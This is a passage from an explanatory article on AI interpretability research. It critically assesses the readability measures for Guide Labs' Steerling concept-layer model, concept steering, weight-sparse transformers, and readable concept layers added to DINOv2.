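| Concept loss | Errors in detecting the labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the scores that comes from concepts and not the remainder | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | How well a concept's top tokens match its name, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

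Guide Labs concludes that by these measures, the model becomes easier to understand as it becomes more capable. Each measure has problems, though.

Concept contribution counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. In the "goal" example it would be $(1.85 + 1.20)/4 = 76\%$, although the named concepts account for only 46%. A model that used no named concepts could still score 100%. Steerling's 0.876 therefore means that about 12% of the scores bypasses the concepts, and another share, possibly a large one, comes from unnamed concepts.

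The concept loss is an average over all the named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In one evaluation, Guide Labs' labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If that is typical, a program could ignore the text, give every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732, and still have a loss of about 0.002. Steerling's concept loss is therefore weak evidence that it detects concepts well.

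The predicted independence loss depends on the method. The prediction of 2.16 comes from a curve that uses only total compute. A second curve, which treats model size and the amount of training text separately, fitted the small models better and predicted 0.62. Steerling's loss was lower than the first prediction and much higher than the second. The loss also changed greatly with model size fixed. It rose to about 2.7 late in the main training run, fell to 1.55 after mid-training, and reached 2.86 after instruction training, so the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as scale.

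Concept alignment is the most informative of the four because the main training run doesn't directly reward it. But Mistral-Small both named the concepts and judged the alignment, and a judge from another model family might give lower scores. Alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third of Steerling's main run and then fell to 3.73, so longer training of the same model did not keep improving it.

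The other three measures are close to what the training minimises, so they should improve with compute as any training loss does. All four require a concept layer, so they can't show whether Steerling is more readable than an ordinary model, or whether its earlier layers become clearer with size. Guide Labs has shown that its concept layer works better in larger models, but not that larger models are easier to understand.

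None of the four measures involves human readers. In a stronger test, people would see the concept contributions for one text and try to predict how Steerling will behave on another. Guide Labs has released the model, so outside researchers could run this test.

### Steering by name

Steering tests whether the named directions control what the model writes. Guide Labs added a concept's direction $K_i$ to the model's activations at several layers, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. Over 72 concepts, the model from the main training run averaged 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for fluency. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for fluency, a better balance. Some less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered.

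This shows a limit of the exact sum, since a direction with a known effect in the last step can have little effect when researchers add it earlier. The earlier layers have never received it in that form. The team therefore trained the model to respond to added directions. In a controlled run, this raised presence from 1.21 to 1.24 and fluency from 0.99 to 1.14, with little change in benchmark scores.

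### Fewer connections instead of named concepts

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself easier to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. If a neuron takes input from 10 others instead of 1,000, someone tracing its behaviour has far fewer connections to check.

The researchers compared the sparse models with dense ones that had a similar loss on general text. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed these parts.

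The comparison holds the loss constant, so the factor of 16 doesn't show how much sparsity raises the loss. In a network of a given size, forcing weights to zero rules out many functions that the dense network could compute, so the best possible loss can only rise or stay the same. A larger network can make up for this because, with the same number of nonzero weights, a wider network can compute everything a narrower one can and has more ways to arrange its connections. In principle, then, making the network larger improves the trade-off between capability and readable circuits, although the developer has to build a larger network to reach the same loss.

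*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by trying to explain single weights. It tests a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. It could interpret a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Because it counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, the fraction for nonzero weights is the one that matters.

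A small circuit shows how a model reaches its answer, but people still have to work out what its parts mean. Steerling's concepts have names from the start, but most of the computation that produces them is hidden. The evidence for small circuits comes from simple tasks, whereas Guide Labs has trained a general language model with 8 billion parameters.

Sparse training may also help researchers interpret existing models. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between its representations and those of an existing dense model. They trained these so that networks mixing layers from the two models would predict text well. Researchers can then relate the dense model's activations to a more readable network, as long as the two models compute in similar ways.

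### Readable layers on a frozen DINOv2

In vision, researchers have added readable layers to DINOv2 without retraining it. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, replace its output with a description made of discrete parts:

1. Choose at most 16 concepts for the picture from a learned dictionary of 1,024.
2. Assign every position in the picture to exactly one of them, such as "wheel".
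3. Give each concept a code from a learned list that records how it looks in this picture, for example which type of wheel it is.
4. Use a small transformer to reconstruct DINOv2's vector for the whole picture from this description alone.

The dictionary is learned without labels or text. A linear classifier trained on the reconstructed vectors reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. On four datasets that require finer distinctions, such as between bird species, accuracy was 0 to 2.2 points lower.

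The description is less compact than "at most 16 concepts" suggests, because it includes a map of where each one occurs. Choosing one of 16 concepts takes 4 bits, so a map with 256 positions can hold up to 1,024 bits. DisParQ's map is finer than DINOv2's grid of patches. The classifier might use details of the shapes that someone reading a list of parts would overlook. The small transformer that turns the description back into a vector doesn't compute a readable sum, so it is easier to see what information it receives than how it uses it.

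Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, built a classifier that is easier to read. A small network converts each of DINOv2's patch vectors into features, and the classifier averages each feature over the picture. It keeps only 50 features, assigns exactly five to each category, and scores each category by the unweighted sum of its five. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird, for instance, share four features, so the classifier can distinguish them only by the fifth. For Brewer's blackbird, that feature is active on the beak, which ornithologists also use to identify birds.

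DINO-QPM, with its readable layer, was more accurate than a linear classifier on DINOv2's ordinary output. But the linear classifier lacks DINO-QPM's small network, which learns from the category labels and can reshape DINOv2's features for the task, so this extra training may explain the gain. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers would have to compare DINO-QPM with the same small network followed by an unrestricted final layer.

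Both methods work with little or no loss of accuracy, but they leave DINOv2's own layers unchanged. A feature that is active on a bird's beak may therefore depend partly on the rest of the bird, as with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries.
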